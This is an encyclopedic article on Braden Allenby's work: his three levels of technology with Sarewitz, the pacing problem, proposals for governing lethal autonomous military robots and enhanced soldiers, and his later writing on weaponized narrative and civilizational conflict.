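# Braden Allenby on the techno-human condition, military AI and cognitive warfare

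## Allenby's career and the three levels of technology

Braden R. Allenby is an American environmental scientist, lawyer and professor of engineering and ethics at Arizona State University (ASU). He writes about technologies that change faster than law and government can adapt. His early books covered industrial ecology, the study of how materials and energy pass through factories, products and waste. He later turned to military robots, weaponized narrative (stories that an adversary spreads to divide a society) and artificial intelligence. Much of this later work builds on *The Techno-Human Condition*, a short book he wrote with Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at ASU. The title is their name for a state in which people and their technologies shape each other, so that nobody can understand one without the other.

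Allenby completed a degree in environmental studies at Yale in 1972 and then served as an officer in the US Army Corps of Engineers until 1975, according to the biographical note *brad allenby*. He earned law and economics degrees from the University of Virginia in 1978 and 1979 and a doctorate in environmental sciences from Rutgers in 1992, according to *Braden Allenby* from Arizona State University (ASU). Before joining ASU, he worked for the telephone company AT&T for more than twenty years. AGCI's *Brad Allenby* lists his posts there as counsel, senior environmental counsel, research vice president for technology and environment, and vice president for environment, health and safety. In 1995 and 1996 he also directed energy and environmental systems at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He left AT&T for ASU in 2004 (Arizona State University, 2013).

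At ASU he founded the Center for Earth Systems Engineering and Management. The field starts from the observation that human activity already alters the climate and the water, carbon and nitrogen cycles, which makes people managers of the planet whether they meant to be or not. Allenby probably came to study war through his work on human enhancement. Between 2006 and 2011 he and Sarewitz took part in a university project on transhumanism, during which Allenby also held a fellowship at the US Naval Academy. In their book, they suggested that American troops in Afghanistan were the most enhanced people in the world, a line noted by the Times Higher Education reviewer. Christina Bieber Lake, in *Humanity+?*, her 2013 review for *Books and Culture*, picked out their forecast that "economic efficiency and competition for military and cultural dominance" would steer technology, whatever anyone thought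 about better human beings. Anyone who expects that has a reason to study armies, and Allenby became founding chair of CETMONS, a consortium on emerging technologies and military operations.

### The quarrel over enhancement

*The Techno-Human Condition* (Allenby and Sarewitz, 2011), which MIT Press published in April 2011, uses transhumanism to introduce its subject. Transhumanists hope to use drugs, implants and genetic engineering to take people past their present biological limits and greatly extend their lives. A student essay at Colby College quotes passages, with page numbers, in which Allenby and Sarewitz distinguish two conversations about transhumanism. One is about what living people do to themselves, from replacing worn-out hips to taking pills for concentration. The other, which is the one they care about, concerns what it means to be human while society and technology change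 together.

Enthusiasts and opponents of enhancement mostly argue about the first level. Kyle Munkittrick, a bioethics blogger, took the enthusiasts' side in a debate with Allenby on *Slate* in September 2011. Reason's *Debating Extreme Human Enhancement Over at Slate Magazine* reported that, when asked whether people want to be transhuman, Munkittrick answered "Yes, absolutely." Opponents would rather have the state step in. Allenby and Sarewitz think both camps make two assumptions: that enhancement is an individual choice, so the only question is whether to allow it, and that someone can foresee its effects well enough to be for or against them.

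Allenby used an example from school to argue against the first assumption. Global Issues' *Concerns Loom over Implications of Enhancement Technology* (2011) describes a public forum in Washington where he asked his audience to imagine a class preparing for the SAT, the American college entrance test. If one pupil takes a drug that raises scores, little changes for the others, but if a quarter of them do, the curve begins to shift. In his own contribution to the *Slate* debate, *It's Impossible To Predict Whether a Technology Will Be a "Good" or "Bad" Thing* (2011), he set the numbers differently. With 25 percent enhanced he could still compete, but with 75 percent he would be "the new subnormal." These figures are illustrative, and the exact share matters less than the mechanism. Pupils who don't take the drug lose ground because of what others choose. If the whole class takes it, nobody's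 rank improves, so the class does not benefit even though each pupil had a good reason to take the drug.

They also reject the second assumption. Allenby doubted that Gottlieb Daimler, with his new engine in 1885, foresaw climate change or the politics of Middle Eastern oil. On this view, more study would not have helped Daimler much, because societies reorganized themselves around the engine, and no one could study choices those societies had not yet made.

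### Three levels

Allenby and Sarewitz sort technology into three levels to show where prediction works and where it stops working. *We've made a world we cannot control* (Allenby and Sarewitz, 2011), a magazine article published in the weeks after the Fukushima nuclear accident, gives the clearest short explanation, using a reactor as the example. At Level I, a technology is a tool with a job. The reactor produces a steady supply of electricity, and an engineer can check whether it does. At Level II, the tool belongs to a network of other technologies and institutions that determine what it achieves in practice. The reactor feeds a grid, and the grid supports factories, transport and communications. At Level III, the technology is part of planet-wide systems in which human, built and natural parts all affect each other. Nuclear power interacts with the movement of tectonic plates, the fear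 of global warming and the demand for higher living standards, and nobody can fully understand or control the result.

The book's readers seem to remember its air travel example best. A jet aircraft is a very reliable Level I technology that flies at a predictable speed and almost never crashes. But a passenger's arrival time also depends on security queues, overbooked flights, baggage handling, airline schedules and the weather. This is Level II, which is much less reliable even when no part of the aircraft has failed, and a better engine would not shorten the queues. At Level III, air travel has had effects that no airliner designer intended. In Lake's summary of the book, it has helped to create mass-market consumer capitalism and consumer credit. It has also changed how people think about distance, terrorism and the environment.

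Reviewers have placed the spread of disease at different levels. Lake puts the spread of SARS by intercontinental flights at Level II, while Rob Harle, reviewing *The Techno-Human Condition* for the art-and-science journal *Leonardo*, puts the rapid spread of disease at Level III. Allenby and Sarewitz admit that the boundaries are unclear. For most purposes this does no harm, since the levels are a way of asking wider and wider questions about the same object, but it matters when they attach advice to a level. They write that ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning works "only weakly" at Level II and can do more harm than good at Level III. An airport doctor deciding whether to screen passengers would want to know which level applies, and she could not settle that from the scheme. Epidemiologists model the spread of disease along air routes with some success, so placing an effect at Level III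 does not by itself show that nobody can predict it.

The book also uses the railway as a historical example. A train takes a passenger from one town to another. It depends on companies, safety rules and a settled public idea of what a railway is for. *The Techno-Human Condition*, a review in The Humanist, recounts the wider effects. Railways pushed countries into standard time, because companies could not run fast trains across dozens of local clocks, and they let a small state like Prussia mass its troops quickly enough to beat its enemies.

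### What vaccines do and do not settle

Allenby and Sarewitz use vaccination as their example of a technology that works. An injection changes a child's immune system, and she can then expect not to catch the disease. Sarewitz had already tried to explain this kind of success in 2008, when he and the economist Richard Nelson published three rules for telling which social problems a technical fix can solve. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets them out. The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to the solution. People must be able to judge the results by criteria that few of them dispute. And research should improve a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccines meet all three rules, and Sarewitz and Nelson contrast them with the teaching of reading, which meets none. No teaching method has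 won out, and a century of effort has produced no compelling evidence that results have improved.

Vaccines succeed partly because they depend little on the institutions around them. Sarewitz and Nelson point out that American vaccination works even inside a health care system that they call notoriously dysfunctional. Somebody still has to make the doses, pay for them, deliver them and persuade parents to accept them, and a trial that proves the injection protects the people who receive it doesn't test those steps.

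Roger Pielke Jr. later applied the three rules to Covid-19 in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, written a year after the first reports from Wuhan, when vaccinations had just begun. He did not doubt the value of vaccines themselves. The United States went from almost 58,000 polio cases in 1952 to none in 2000. But he recognized that vaccine hesitancy and global coverage were still open problems, and that a vaccine's success can weaken people's willingness to take it. People who have never seen a case of polio no longer see what the vaccine does for them, so their willingness may come to depend on trust in health authorities. This combination of effective vaccines and uneven uptake fits the distinction between Level I and Level II. The case also counts slightly against Allenby and Sarewitz's gloomier remarks about Level II, since campaigners have eliminated diseases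 from whole countries by using ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning to improve delivery and trust.

Allenby and Sarewitz note that at Level III the same vaccines changed how long people expect to live and added to regional and global population pressures. They use this to show that the question "does it work?" has a clear answer at only one level, and do not count it against vaccination.

### Category confusion and the invasion of Iraq

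The practical point of the scheme is to warn against expecting a Level I tool to solve a Level II or Level III problem, a mistake the book calls category confusion. Harle takes this to be the main thesis. According to the book, transhumanists make the mistake when they move from "this implant improves memory" to "implants will give us a wiser society." Lake illustrates it with the idea that parents could end racial discrimination by selecting their children's genes until the visible differences disappeared. The selection might work perfectly without removing the causes of discrimination.

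The book's political example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Publishers Weekly's *The Techno-Human Condition* (2011) quotes the authors' charge that the invasion conflated "technological dominance and military power at Level I" with national security at Level III. The invading force was extremely good at its immediate job and took Baghdad in about three weeks. Governing the country afterwards required police, courts, electricity and political bargains among Iraqis, none of which precision weapons supply. Whether Americans ended up safer depended on still wider factors, such as regional politics and the appeal of armed movements in the region. The authors find the same confusion in the American response to terrorism.

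This account is more persuasive as a description of what went wrong than as an explanation. Classifying the failure by level after the fact does not show that officials in 2003 reasoned from military superiority to national security. They also held false beliefs about Iraqi weapons, and a historian could explain much of the disaster by bad intelligence and thin planning without mentioning levels. In 2002, the scheme would have given officials a useful question to ask, namely at which level their stated goal lay and what they had that worked there. An honest answer would have put the occupation, which was the hard part, at the center of the discussion.

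In the *Slate* debate, Allenby used "category mistake" for the related error of treating an imagined future as fact and basing current policy on it. His example was a campaign by some environmental groups to ban nanotechnology. Nearly all electronics at that time already worked at scales under 100 nanometers, so a ban meant to prevent an imagined danger would have hit a large existing industry.

### Advice for when prediction fails

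Allenby and Sarewitz advise governments and companies on how to act when nobody can foresee Level III effects. They want people with a wider range of world views to create and assess technologies. They also want institutions to imagine many futures in detail, with more options in each, so that they have alternatives if events take a different course. They advise institutions to "muddle through," to "explore with humility," and to use scenarios to aid thinking, never as forecasts. Their examples are farmers who hedge against uncertain weather, aircraft carrier crews who keep learning from their own operations, and companies that plan for several possible markets. They see democratic institutions, which exist to handle disagreement, as the right foundation. Their last precept, addressed to individuals, is "What we believe most deeply, we must distrust most strongly."

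Suppose a health ministry has to decide whether to license a drug that improves memory in healthy students. The advice is to consult teachers, parents and religious groups as well as pharmacologists, to work through what happens if one student in ten takes the drug and if three in four do, and to keep watching after the decision. This is useful, and plenty of ministries do less, but the advice includes no threshold for refusing a license and no sign that should make the ministry reverse one. Allenby thinks it "a step too far" to argue for specific actions now on the strength of hypothetical dangers or benefits. He means this to restrain both supporters and opponents of a technology, but it restrains opponents more, because a technology already on its way to market will usually get there if nobody may act on a forecast.

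Allenby and Sarewitz's models of good practice also have a weakness, because they rely on learning by doing, which is much harder at Level III. A carrier crew finds out within seconds whether a landing went well, a farmer finds out at harvest, and both know what success looks like. Level III effects can take decades to appear, and people then disagree about whether they are good, as Allenby and Sarewitz themselves point out about railways and engines.

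Sarewitz, at least, was more exact in the 2008 rules. An agency choosing whether to fund vaccine research or a new theory of reading can apply the three rules to both proposals and get an answer. But the rules only identify problems that a tool can fix. They don't cover what to do about other problems, which are the book's main subject. The book's most usable advice is probably to avoid approving, funding or fighting for a technology on the ground that it will reform society, because no one can promise that.

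### Reception and replies

Reviews appeared in a Christian book magazine, a humanist magazine, the trade press and academic journals, including one by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles in *Technology and Culture* in 2012. The harshest review described here appeared in Times Higher Education. The reviewer found the historical examples interesting but the lessons "rather banal," since most of them amounted to respecting our own ignorance. The reviewer compared the argument to that of Friedrich Hayek, the economist who held that societies are too complex for central planners, and predicted that policymakers would be unmoved. The reviewer added that the authors admire war games but lack the strategic objective that soldiers bring to them, and that they never say whether they want a transhuman future.

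Allenby more or less accepted that last description on *Slate*. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who opposes radical enhancement, had worried that Allenby thought it was "too late" to stop. Allenby replied that in one sense it was too late when the first ape picked up a bone as a weapon. But he added that "too late" is a value judgment, and that he was not making one, only trying to understand what was out there. His reply is candid, but it does not answer the reviewer's complaint, because someone who gives advice on how to act needs some idea of what the action is for.

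Lake made the same point more sympathetically and with a different argument. She welcomed the book's humility and thought its account of what drives technology could not be repeated too often. But she objected that the authors misrepresent people who urge caution, writing as if they all believe in a fixed human nature that technology must never touch. She also thought they were wrong to dismiss Jacques Ellul, the French sociologist and theologian of technology, as "all Level II, all the time." Her more serious objection was to the precept of distrusting one's deepest beliefs. She argued that if the people in charge of large ethical decisions really lived by it, they might give way to market forces, because without convictions they would have no basis for resisting. She thought they had to keep some guiding story about what is good.

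Two years earlier, in *Slate*, Allenby had warned against "temporal imperialism," the habit of imposing the present's morals on the future. He asked readers to imagine an early opponent of the Enlightenment with the power to stop medicine, so that everyone went on dying at 30 or 35, as the opponent believed God intended. Allenby denied that this made him a relativist. The example gives a reason to hold one's values tentatively, but it does not answer Lake's worry, and it depends on the belief that longer lives are better, which Allenby clearly does not distrust.

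Harle, who warmly recommended the book, also noted that Allenby and Sarewitz use Enlightenment reasoning to attack Enlightenment reasoning, and that they ignore Eastern religions and Aboriginal cosmology, which offer other ways of knowing the world. The first criticism is easy to answer, because Allenby and Sarewitz want to limit where people apply a certain kind of reasoning, and one can argue for a limit on a tool while using it within that limit. The second is harder for them to answer, because they ask for more diverse world views but draw on few.

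The reviewer for The Humanist complained that transhumanists already hold the conversations the book calls for and already know that enhancement will have unforeseen results. The complaint is partly fair, but transhumanists can expect surprises and still claim that the outcome will be good. The reviewer also mocked the book for citing *The Religion of Technology*, mistaking its author, the historian David F. Noble, for David Noebel, an evangelical campaigner.

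Bill Freese, a policy analyst at the International Center for Technology Assessment, raised a different doubt in the Global Issues report. He thought much of the talk about enhancement was hype that companies spread to attract money, and he cited gene therapy as a technology long promised without a breakthrough. Regulators have since approved gene therapies for several inherited diseases, which weakens his example. His general caution holds up better, and it also applies to Allenby and Sarewitz, who say both that nobody can predict these technologies and that they will transform the human species.

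Allenby and Sarewitz do not seem to have fully agreed on whether societies can refuse a technology. At the forum in September 2011, Sarewitz said that people sometimes rise up and reject one, citing genetically modified food in Europe and nuclear power in the United States. That same month, Allenby told Slate's readers that the European Union had tried to keep modified crops from being planted anywhere and had failed. Both can be right, since a society may keep a technology out at home but fail to stop its use abroad. Allenby cared more about the failure abroad. He recalled that Japan, and less formally China, had turned away from gunpowder, and that British and American gunboats later forced their way in. He asked why a country's rivals should give up an enhancement just because that country had done so on ethical grounds.

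## Military robots, enhanced soldiers and rules that lag behind technology

A government that wants to restrain a new weapon has to write rules for it and persuade its rivals to accept them before the weapon changes. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) uses the term "pacing problem" for the general difficulty that technology changes at an accelerating rate while law and ethical oversight do not. Gary Marchant is a law professor and Joseph Herkert an engineering ethicist, both at ASU. The three edited the book from a project funded by the university's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics.

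### Why law falls behind

Andrew Askland, who wrote the book's introduction, credits Allenby with naming "five horsemen": nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, information technology and applied cognitive science. In Askland's summary, Allenby thinks each is powerful alone but that they matter most in combination, because the combinations fall outside any single field. Marchant gives measurements showing that computing power had grown exponentially for decades, as had the speed at which laboratories could read and make DNA. He argues that legislatures, agencies and courts became slower over the same period.

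In Marchant's best example, the US Congress acted in good time but wrote a law as if circumstances would not change. It tied clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard, and in the same statute it told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the old requirements as written became absurd. Marchant's remedies therefore include sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, and regulation by broad principles instead of detailed rules.

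Askland argues that the gap between law and technology matters because law applies principles to facts, and a judge who misunderstands how a technology works cannot apply even a good principle well. He thinks that if lawyers wait until a product is nearly ready for use, it may already be "locked in," meaning that so many other systems depend on it that nobody can change its design. He admits that lawmakers who step in early risk judging an invention by conventions it is about to make obsolete.

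### The 2011 article on military robots

Allenby and Marchant studied the problem in weapons through CETMONS, the Consortium on Emerging Technologies, Military Operations, and National Security. Three ethics centers founded the consortium, the Lincoln Center, the Inamori Center at Case Western Reserve University and the Stockdale Center at the US Naval Academy. Eleven members, including Marchant, Allenby, a roboticist, several philosophers, a retired brigadier general and a Navy arms-control lawyer, then wrote a law review article. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* is mostly about the American military and uses the term lethal autonomous robot (LAR) for a robotic weapon that can use lethal force without human control or intervention.

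They give four reasons why armies want robots. With robots, one soldier can do the work of several, a force can fight over a larger area, each soldier can see and strike farther, and machines can take the jobs most likely to get someone killed. Robots don't need to make their own decisions to do any of this, but two other problems push armies toward autonomy. A robot that loses its radio link has to carry on alone, and a person who must approve every shot slows down a system that could react much faster. Some weapons could already fire on their own. The Phalanx gun on navy ships finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles, and the CAPTOR sea mine can launch a torpedo.

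They conclude from these trends that "autonomous robots will ultimately be deployed" in war. Part of their evidence is a 2001 mandate from Congress that a third of ground vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The Army came nowhere near that target, so military plans are weak evidence, at least about when such robots will be deployed.

#### Could a robot obey the law better than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist among the eleven, thought it could. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it is looking at. It feels no anger or panic. It could have better sensors than a human and combine reports from many sources faster. It could also watch the soldiers in its unit and report their crimes, and its presence alone might prevent some. The article's example of human failure is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.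 One cause may have been "scenario fulfillment," in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes Arkin's proposed "ethical governor", which works in two steps. The robot first checks whether the laws of war or its rules of engagement forbid the attack, and whether its orders require it. If the attack passes, the robot estimates the attack's military value and the likely harm to civilians, and fires only if that harm is as low as the military need allows. Arkin conceded that it was too early to know whether this would work.

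Machines also make mistakes. Patriot missile batteries, which the article lists among the forerunners of LARs, shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A machine built without fear may still mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile. Arkin is in effect predicting that machines will err less often than soldiers, and only testing under realistic conditions could confirm this.

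#### Responsibility, unpredictability and easier wars

The philosopher Robert Sparrow considered whether the programmer, the commander or the machine is to blame if a robot commits a war crime, and found serious difficulties with all three answers. Marchant and colleagues take no side, but they show how far liability might reach. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers surrendered to an unarmed American drone by waving makeshift white flags. If a civilian programmer forgot to make an armed robot recognize a white flag, a court might hold the programmer responsible years later. They borrow another case from the writer P. W. Singer, in which a bartender points a finger like a gun at a customer to cure his hiccups and a robot sentry shoots the bartender.

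Unpredictability makes it harder to decide who is to blame for what a robot does. Teams write programs with millions of lines of code, and no member knows the whole program. Designers also want robots that learn, so that they can cope with situations nobody planned for, such as an unfamiliar town. But learning also makes a robot's behavior in those situations hard to guarantee. If designers could predict what it would learn, they could simply program it to behave that way from the start.

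The third objection comes from the philosopher Peter Asaro. He argues that the prospect of losing soldiers is a major reason countries avoid war, so leaders who can send machines may try less hard to find a peaceful solution. Marchant and colleagues reply that nobody is obliged to keep war deadly for their own soldiers, and that a country with a just cause might welcome losing fewer of them. They accept, however, that someone would have to monitor the leaders.

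#### Saving soldiers and sustaining power

The article then applies the first two levels of *The Techno-Human Condition*, probably in Allenby's words, since the passage cites his earlier work. At Level I, which covers the tool and its immediate job, robots save soldiers' lives, as they did by finding and destroying bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Saving lives cannot fully explain why the United States wants robots, because First World War generals sent 100,000 men at a time against machine guns and thought little of it. The rest of the explanation comes from Level II, which covers institutions and society. Americans expect their military to be able to fight anywhere in the world, but they are no longer willing to accept casualties, and an aging population supplies fewer young recruits. The military therefore needs to raise its productivity, which the article defines as "mission accomplishment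 per soldier lost."

This is the best use of the levels in Allenby's writing on war because it changes what one would expect to happen. If robots were only a way to save lives, an army could stop buying them when it found better armor, but an army that needs them to keep fighting at all will be much harder to persuade to give them up. The analysis also strengthens Asaro's objection more than the article acknowledges. The Level II benefit is that a country can keep using force with losses its voters will accept, which is what Asaro fears.

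#### Cargo or a gun

Marchant and colleagues also doubt that rules aimed at the hardware would work. The same robot can carry supplies one day and a machine gun the next, and "autonomous" may mean only that it chooses its own route to a depot. The Navy's Aegis fire-control system has four settings, ranging from one in which people decide when to fire to one in which the computer does whatever it calculates will save the ship. In their view, a lethal autonomous robot (LAR) is "more of a cultural construct than a technology," because it is defined by the intention to kill. If a rule banned the weapon, engineers could still improve the vehicle, sensors and software for other purposes, and anyone could later combine them.

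Some treaties restrict technology according to its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. But the article notes that such limits are exceptionally hard to verify without highly intrusive inspections. An inspector can count missiles, but whether a robot is allowed to fire may depend on a software setting. Rules about use therefore depend largely on trust, though they address the actual concern. Rules about hardware are easier to check but also easier to evade.

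#### From treaties to codes of conduct

No treaty dealt specifically with military robots in 2011. The general principles of the laws of war applied to them, but the authors thought these too ambiguous to control LARs alone. They therefore set out six kinds of restriction that negotiators could borrow from existing treaties:

- Acquisition: the Biological Weapons Convention forbids every member to acquire such weapons. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep theirs and forbids the other members to get any.
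- Research and development: the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development of chemical munitions. Few if any treaties ban all useful research.
- Testing: a 1963 treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.
- Deployment: in 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each.
- Transfer: the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to give their weapons to anyone.
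- Use: a 1995 protocol forbids the use of lasers designed to blind people, though countries may still develop and stockpile them.

Treaties of this kind bind only the states that join them, and members can leave. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn from the Mine Ban Treaty, which the article gives as an example of a full prohibition.

The authors expected "soft law", norms that guide conduct without being legally enforceable, to come before treaties. Treaties take years to negotiate, are hard to enforce and cannot easily be updated when the technology changes. A few interested parties can start developing soft law almost at once.

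The simplest form is a code of conduct. Geneticists discussed safety rules for their own experiments at Asilomar in California in 1975, and the US National Institutes of Health made them conditions for funding a year later. One weakness of codes is that anyone can write one. Three groups had proposed competing codes for synthetic biology, and nothing established which took precedence. Regular talks between officials are a step beyond codes. The proposed model is the Australia Group, whose 41 member countries agree on lists of materials useful for making chemical or biological weapons and then control exports under their own laws. Confidence-building measures go a little further. Countries might share technical information about LARs, or promise not to deploy them for a limited time.

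The last option is a framework convention, a treaty that at first creates little more than an annual meeting and a procedure for adding stronger rules. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer began this way, and governments later added the Montreal Protocol. Reluctant states can join because it commits them to very little at first.

In the pacing-problem book, Brian Rappert is less hopeful about codes. He had worked on codes against biological weapons and, according to Askland's summary, found that they mostly described what scientists already did. He still thought discussing codes was worthwhile because it raised awareness and built shared agendas. Marchant and colleagues cite him and defend codes on the same grounds. That defense is modest when armies have strong reasons to want a weapon, since discussion alone would not make them give it up.

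### The case for a ban

The 2012 report by the campaigning organization Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The report counted weapons with a human supervisor as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to be meaningful. Singer had described operators of an automatic gun who had half a second to overrule it and seldom dared to.

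The report argues that the laws of war require human judgment. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians, often when neither wears a uniform. In the report's example, a frightened mother runs toward a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A soldier would understand her fear, but a robot might see one person charging and two people armed. The law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch doubts that an algorithm could weigh the benefit of killing an enemy leader against the danger to a school bus that has just turned into his street.

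Other objections to military robots would remain even if their sensors were perfect. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and a dictator with robots would not have to worry about that. A human soldier might spare a child who points a gun at him, even when the law allows him to shoot. A court cannot punish a robot that kills unlawfully, and it seems unfair to punish a commander who could not have foreseen the killing.

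These last arguments hold up better today than the legal one. Software has become far better at interpreting scenes since 2012, and Human Rights Watch was too confident in saying that no technical fix could help with a case like the toy guns. The legal examples also come almost entirely from crowded places. A robot that hunts submarines in the open ocean would rarely meet a civilian, so the examples support strict limits on where armed forces use such weapons more than a ban on all of them. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, prefers regulation for a different reason. It argues that the laws of war exist to minimize suffering and that advocates of a ban exaggerate the danger. On that view, a robot that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do would be an improvement, whether or not it felt compassion. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself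 for a machine to decide to kill a person would reject this argument whatever the casualty figures.

Campaigners also reject the idea that autonomous weapons are inevitable. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey called them "evitable." The 2014 E-International Relations essay *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots* lists Marchant and colleagues among writers who treat a ban as unrealistic or dangerous. This is only partly fair, because they predicted that armies would deploy the robots but also listed the ways a treaty could forbid it, and they declined to recommend any one option. Their prediction still favors opponents of a ban, because a diplomat who believes it has little reason to spend years negotiating one.

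### The record up to Geneva

The 2011 article described the small group then seeking a treaty as lacking momentum, but campaigners soon made progress. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, and by that November governments had put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that the article had suggested as a possible framework for new rules. Eighty-seven countries attended the first meeting of experts in May 2014.

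Most of the rules that followed were soft law, as Marchant and colleagues predicted. In 2012, the US Defense Department issued a directive that required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Countries in the Geneva talks agreed on eleven nonbinding principles in 2019. In 2023, the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which dozens of governments have endorsed.

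On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules and gave the experts two years. They left open whether the rules would be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding deal that year. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quoted the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," and reported that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

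Meyer's remark sums up the pacing problem, which explains only part of the delay. The Phalanx gun first went to sea in 1980, so governments have had more than forty years to write rules about it. The 1980 convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision, and the countries with the most advanced weapons want fewer restrictions. Faster diplomacy would not remove either obstacle. The 2011 article warned that states can refuse to join a treaty, but it did not discuss the risk that a state might join the talks and block agreement.

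The 2011 paper's forecast about soft law has held up better than its hope that soft law would lead to firmer rules. Fifteen years later, there are principles, declarations and meetings but no binding limit, and campaigners have not won a ban. Activists cited by ABC News say that drones that choose and strike their own targets have appeared in a few conflicts but have not spread widely. Governments therefore still have some time to act, though less than they had in 2011.

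### Enhanced soldiers

A country short of recruits and unwilling to lose them can replace soldiers with machines or make each soldier harder to tire, wound or kill. Both raise the number of missions accomplished per soldier lost. Marchant and colleagues support their point about the aging population with a magazine report on the Army's hopes of keeping its troops "forever young." They also describe a monkey at Duke University whose brain implant kept a robot in Japan walking, and ask what to call a weapon similarly connected to a human brain. Such a weapon would be partly a robot and partly an enhanced soldier, and a treaty on LARs might not cover it.

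In 2011, Allenby discussed enhancement mainly in terms of competition, asking why a country's rivals should hold back. Competition explains why armies may enhance their soldiers, but it does not determine what armies owe those soldiers. Allenby later edited *The Applied Ethics of Emerging Military and Security Technologies* (2015), a collection of essays by many writers whose views he may not share.

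Consent is the most immediate difficulty, because soldiers obey orders. From 1998 the US military ordered troops to take an anthrax vaccine and punished many who refused. A federal judge stopped the compulsory program in 2004 because regulators had not followed the proper procedure in approving the vaccine for inhaled anthrax. The vaccine was meant to protect the person who took it, whereas a drug that keeps a pilot awake for two days mainly serves the mission, so the pilot has a stronger claim to refuse. Allenby's classroom example suggests that soldiers would feel pressure to take such a drug even without an order. If three-quarters of a unit took it, few of the others would keep refusing for long, because they would be slower than the rest and everybody's safety would depend on them.

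Unlike the effects of a pill, an implant or an altered gene may last for life. Someone would have to maintain a soldier's implant after the soldier left the army, and removing it might be dangerous or take away an ability the veteran had come to rely on. If the implant stayed in, the veteran would compete with unenhanced people for civilian jobs. An army could avoid most of these problems by using only reversible enhancements, but it would give up some military advantage.

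Enhanced soldiers would also strain the laws of war, which assume an ordinary human body. Soldiers may not attack an enemy whose wounds have put him out of the fight, but a man who feels no pain might keep shooting with injuries that would stop anyone else. His opponents would learn to fire again to be sure, and they would also shoot unenhanced soldiers lying wounded nearby. The ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering has a similar weakness. The Red Cross once proposed prohibiting any weapon that killed more than 25 percent of its victims on the battlefield. Governments rejected the test, but under a rule like it, a crueler weapon could pass if enhanced troops survived wounds that kill other people.

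## Weaponized narrative and conflict between whole societies

Rules for robots and enhanced soldiers are written for conflicts fought by armed forces. In September 2016 Allenby published a short book, *The Rightful Place of Science: Future Conflict & Emerging Technologies*, about conflict that spreads well beyond the military. CSPO, the ASU science policy center that published it, lists culture, economics, technology and politics among the new arenas of conflict. It adds that terrorist groups and corporations now compete with tools that only governments used to have.

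Allenby had already named this "civilizational conflict" in *The paradox of dominance* (2015), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Armies are one part of such a conflict, which targets a society's culture, finance, politics and identity as well as its armed forces. He argued that the United States is so dominant in conventional weapons that its competitors have to look for other ways to hurt it.

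The wider contest makes it hard to tell when a war has started. In *ASU professor explores the technological future of military conflict* (2016), an interview with the student newspaper The State Press, Allenby imagined someone planting "software bombs" that could destroy the data behind American financial transactions, and asked at what point this becomes an attack. He also suggested drafting old people instead of young ones, since modern forces need programmers more than fit infantry, and a draft would make civilians take an interest in the military again.

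*Emerging Technologies and Geopolitical Conflict* (Allenby, 2016), a set of conference slides, used the same idea to argue against the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. More than 20,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a ban. Allenby replied that Russia and China rely mainly on information technology and give conventional force a secondary role, so a ban on "military AI" would restrain the United States but not its rivals' main tools. That was too simple even then, because both countries were also building large conventional forces. Since 2022 Russia has fought in Ukraine with artillery, armor and huge numbers of drones, and a ban would limit it considerably if it complied.

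### What the Chinese colonels and the Russian general wrote

Allenby bases his account of Russian and Chinese thinking largely on two texts, *Unrestricted Warfare* (1999), by the Chinese colonels Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, and a 2013 article by General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian general staff. *Unrestricted Warfare* argues that war is becoming a matter for politicians, scientists and bankers, and that financial attack is attractive because the attacker can hide it. Gerasimov wrote that nonmilitary means had in many cases become more effective than weapons, and that states used open force mainly at the end of a conflict, to secure success. Allenby concludes that both countries now treat an opponent's whole society as a battlefield.

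Specialists dispute this use of Gerasimov. Much of his article describes how he thought Western governments had brought down regimes in the Arab Spring, so it is at least partly an account of what Russia feared. Mark Galeotti, the Russia scholar whose blog carried the translation Allenby cites, invented the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine" as a catchy title. He publicly apologized for the phrase in 2018 because there was no such doctrine.

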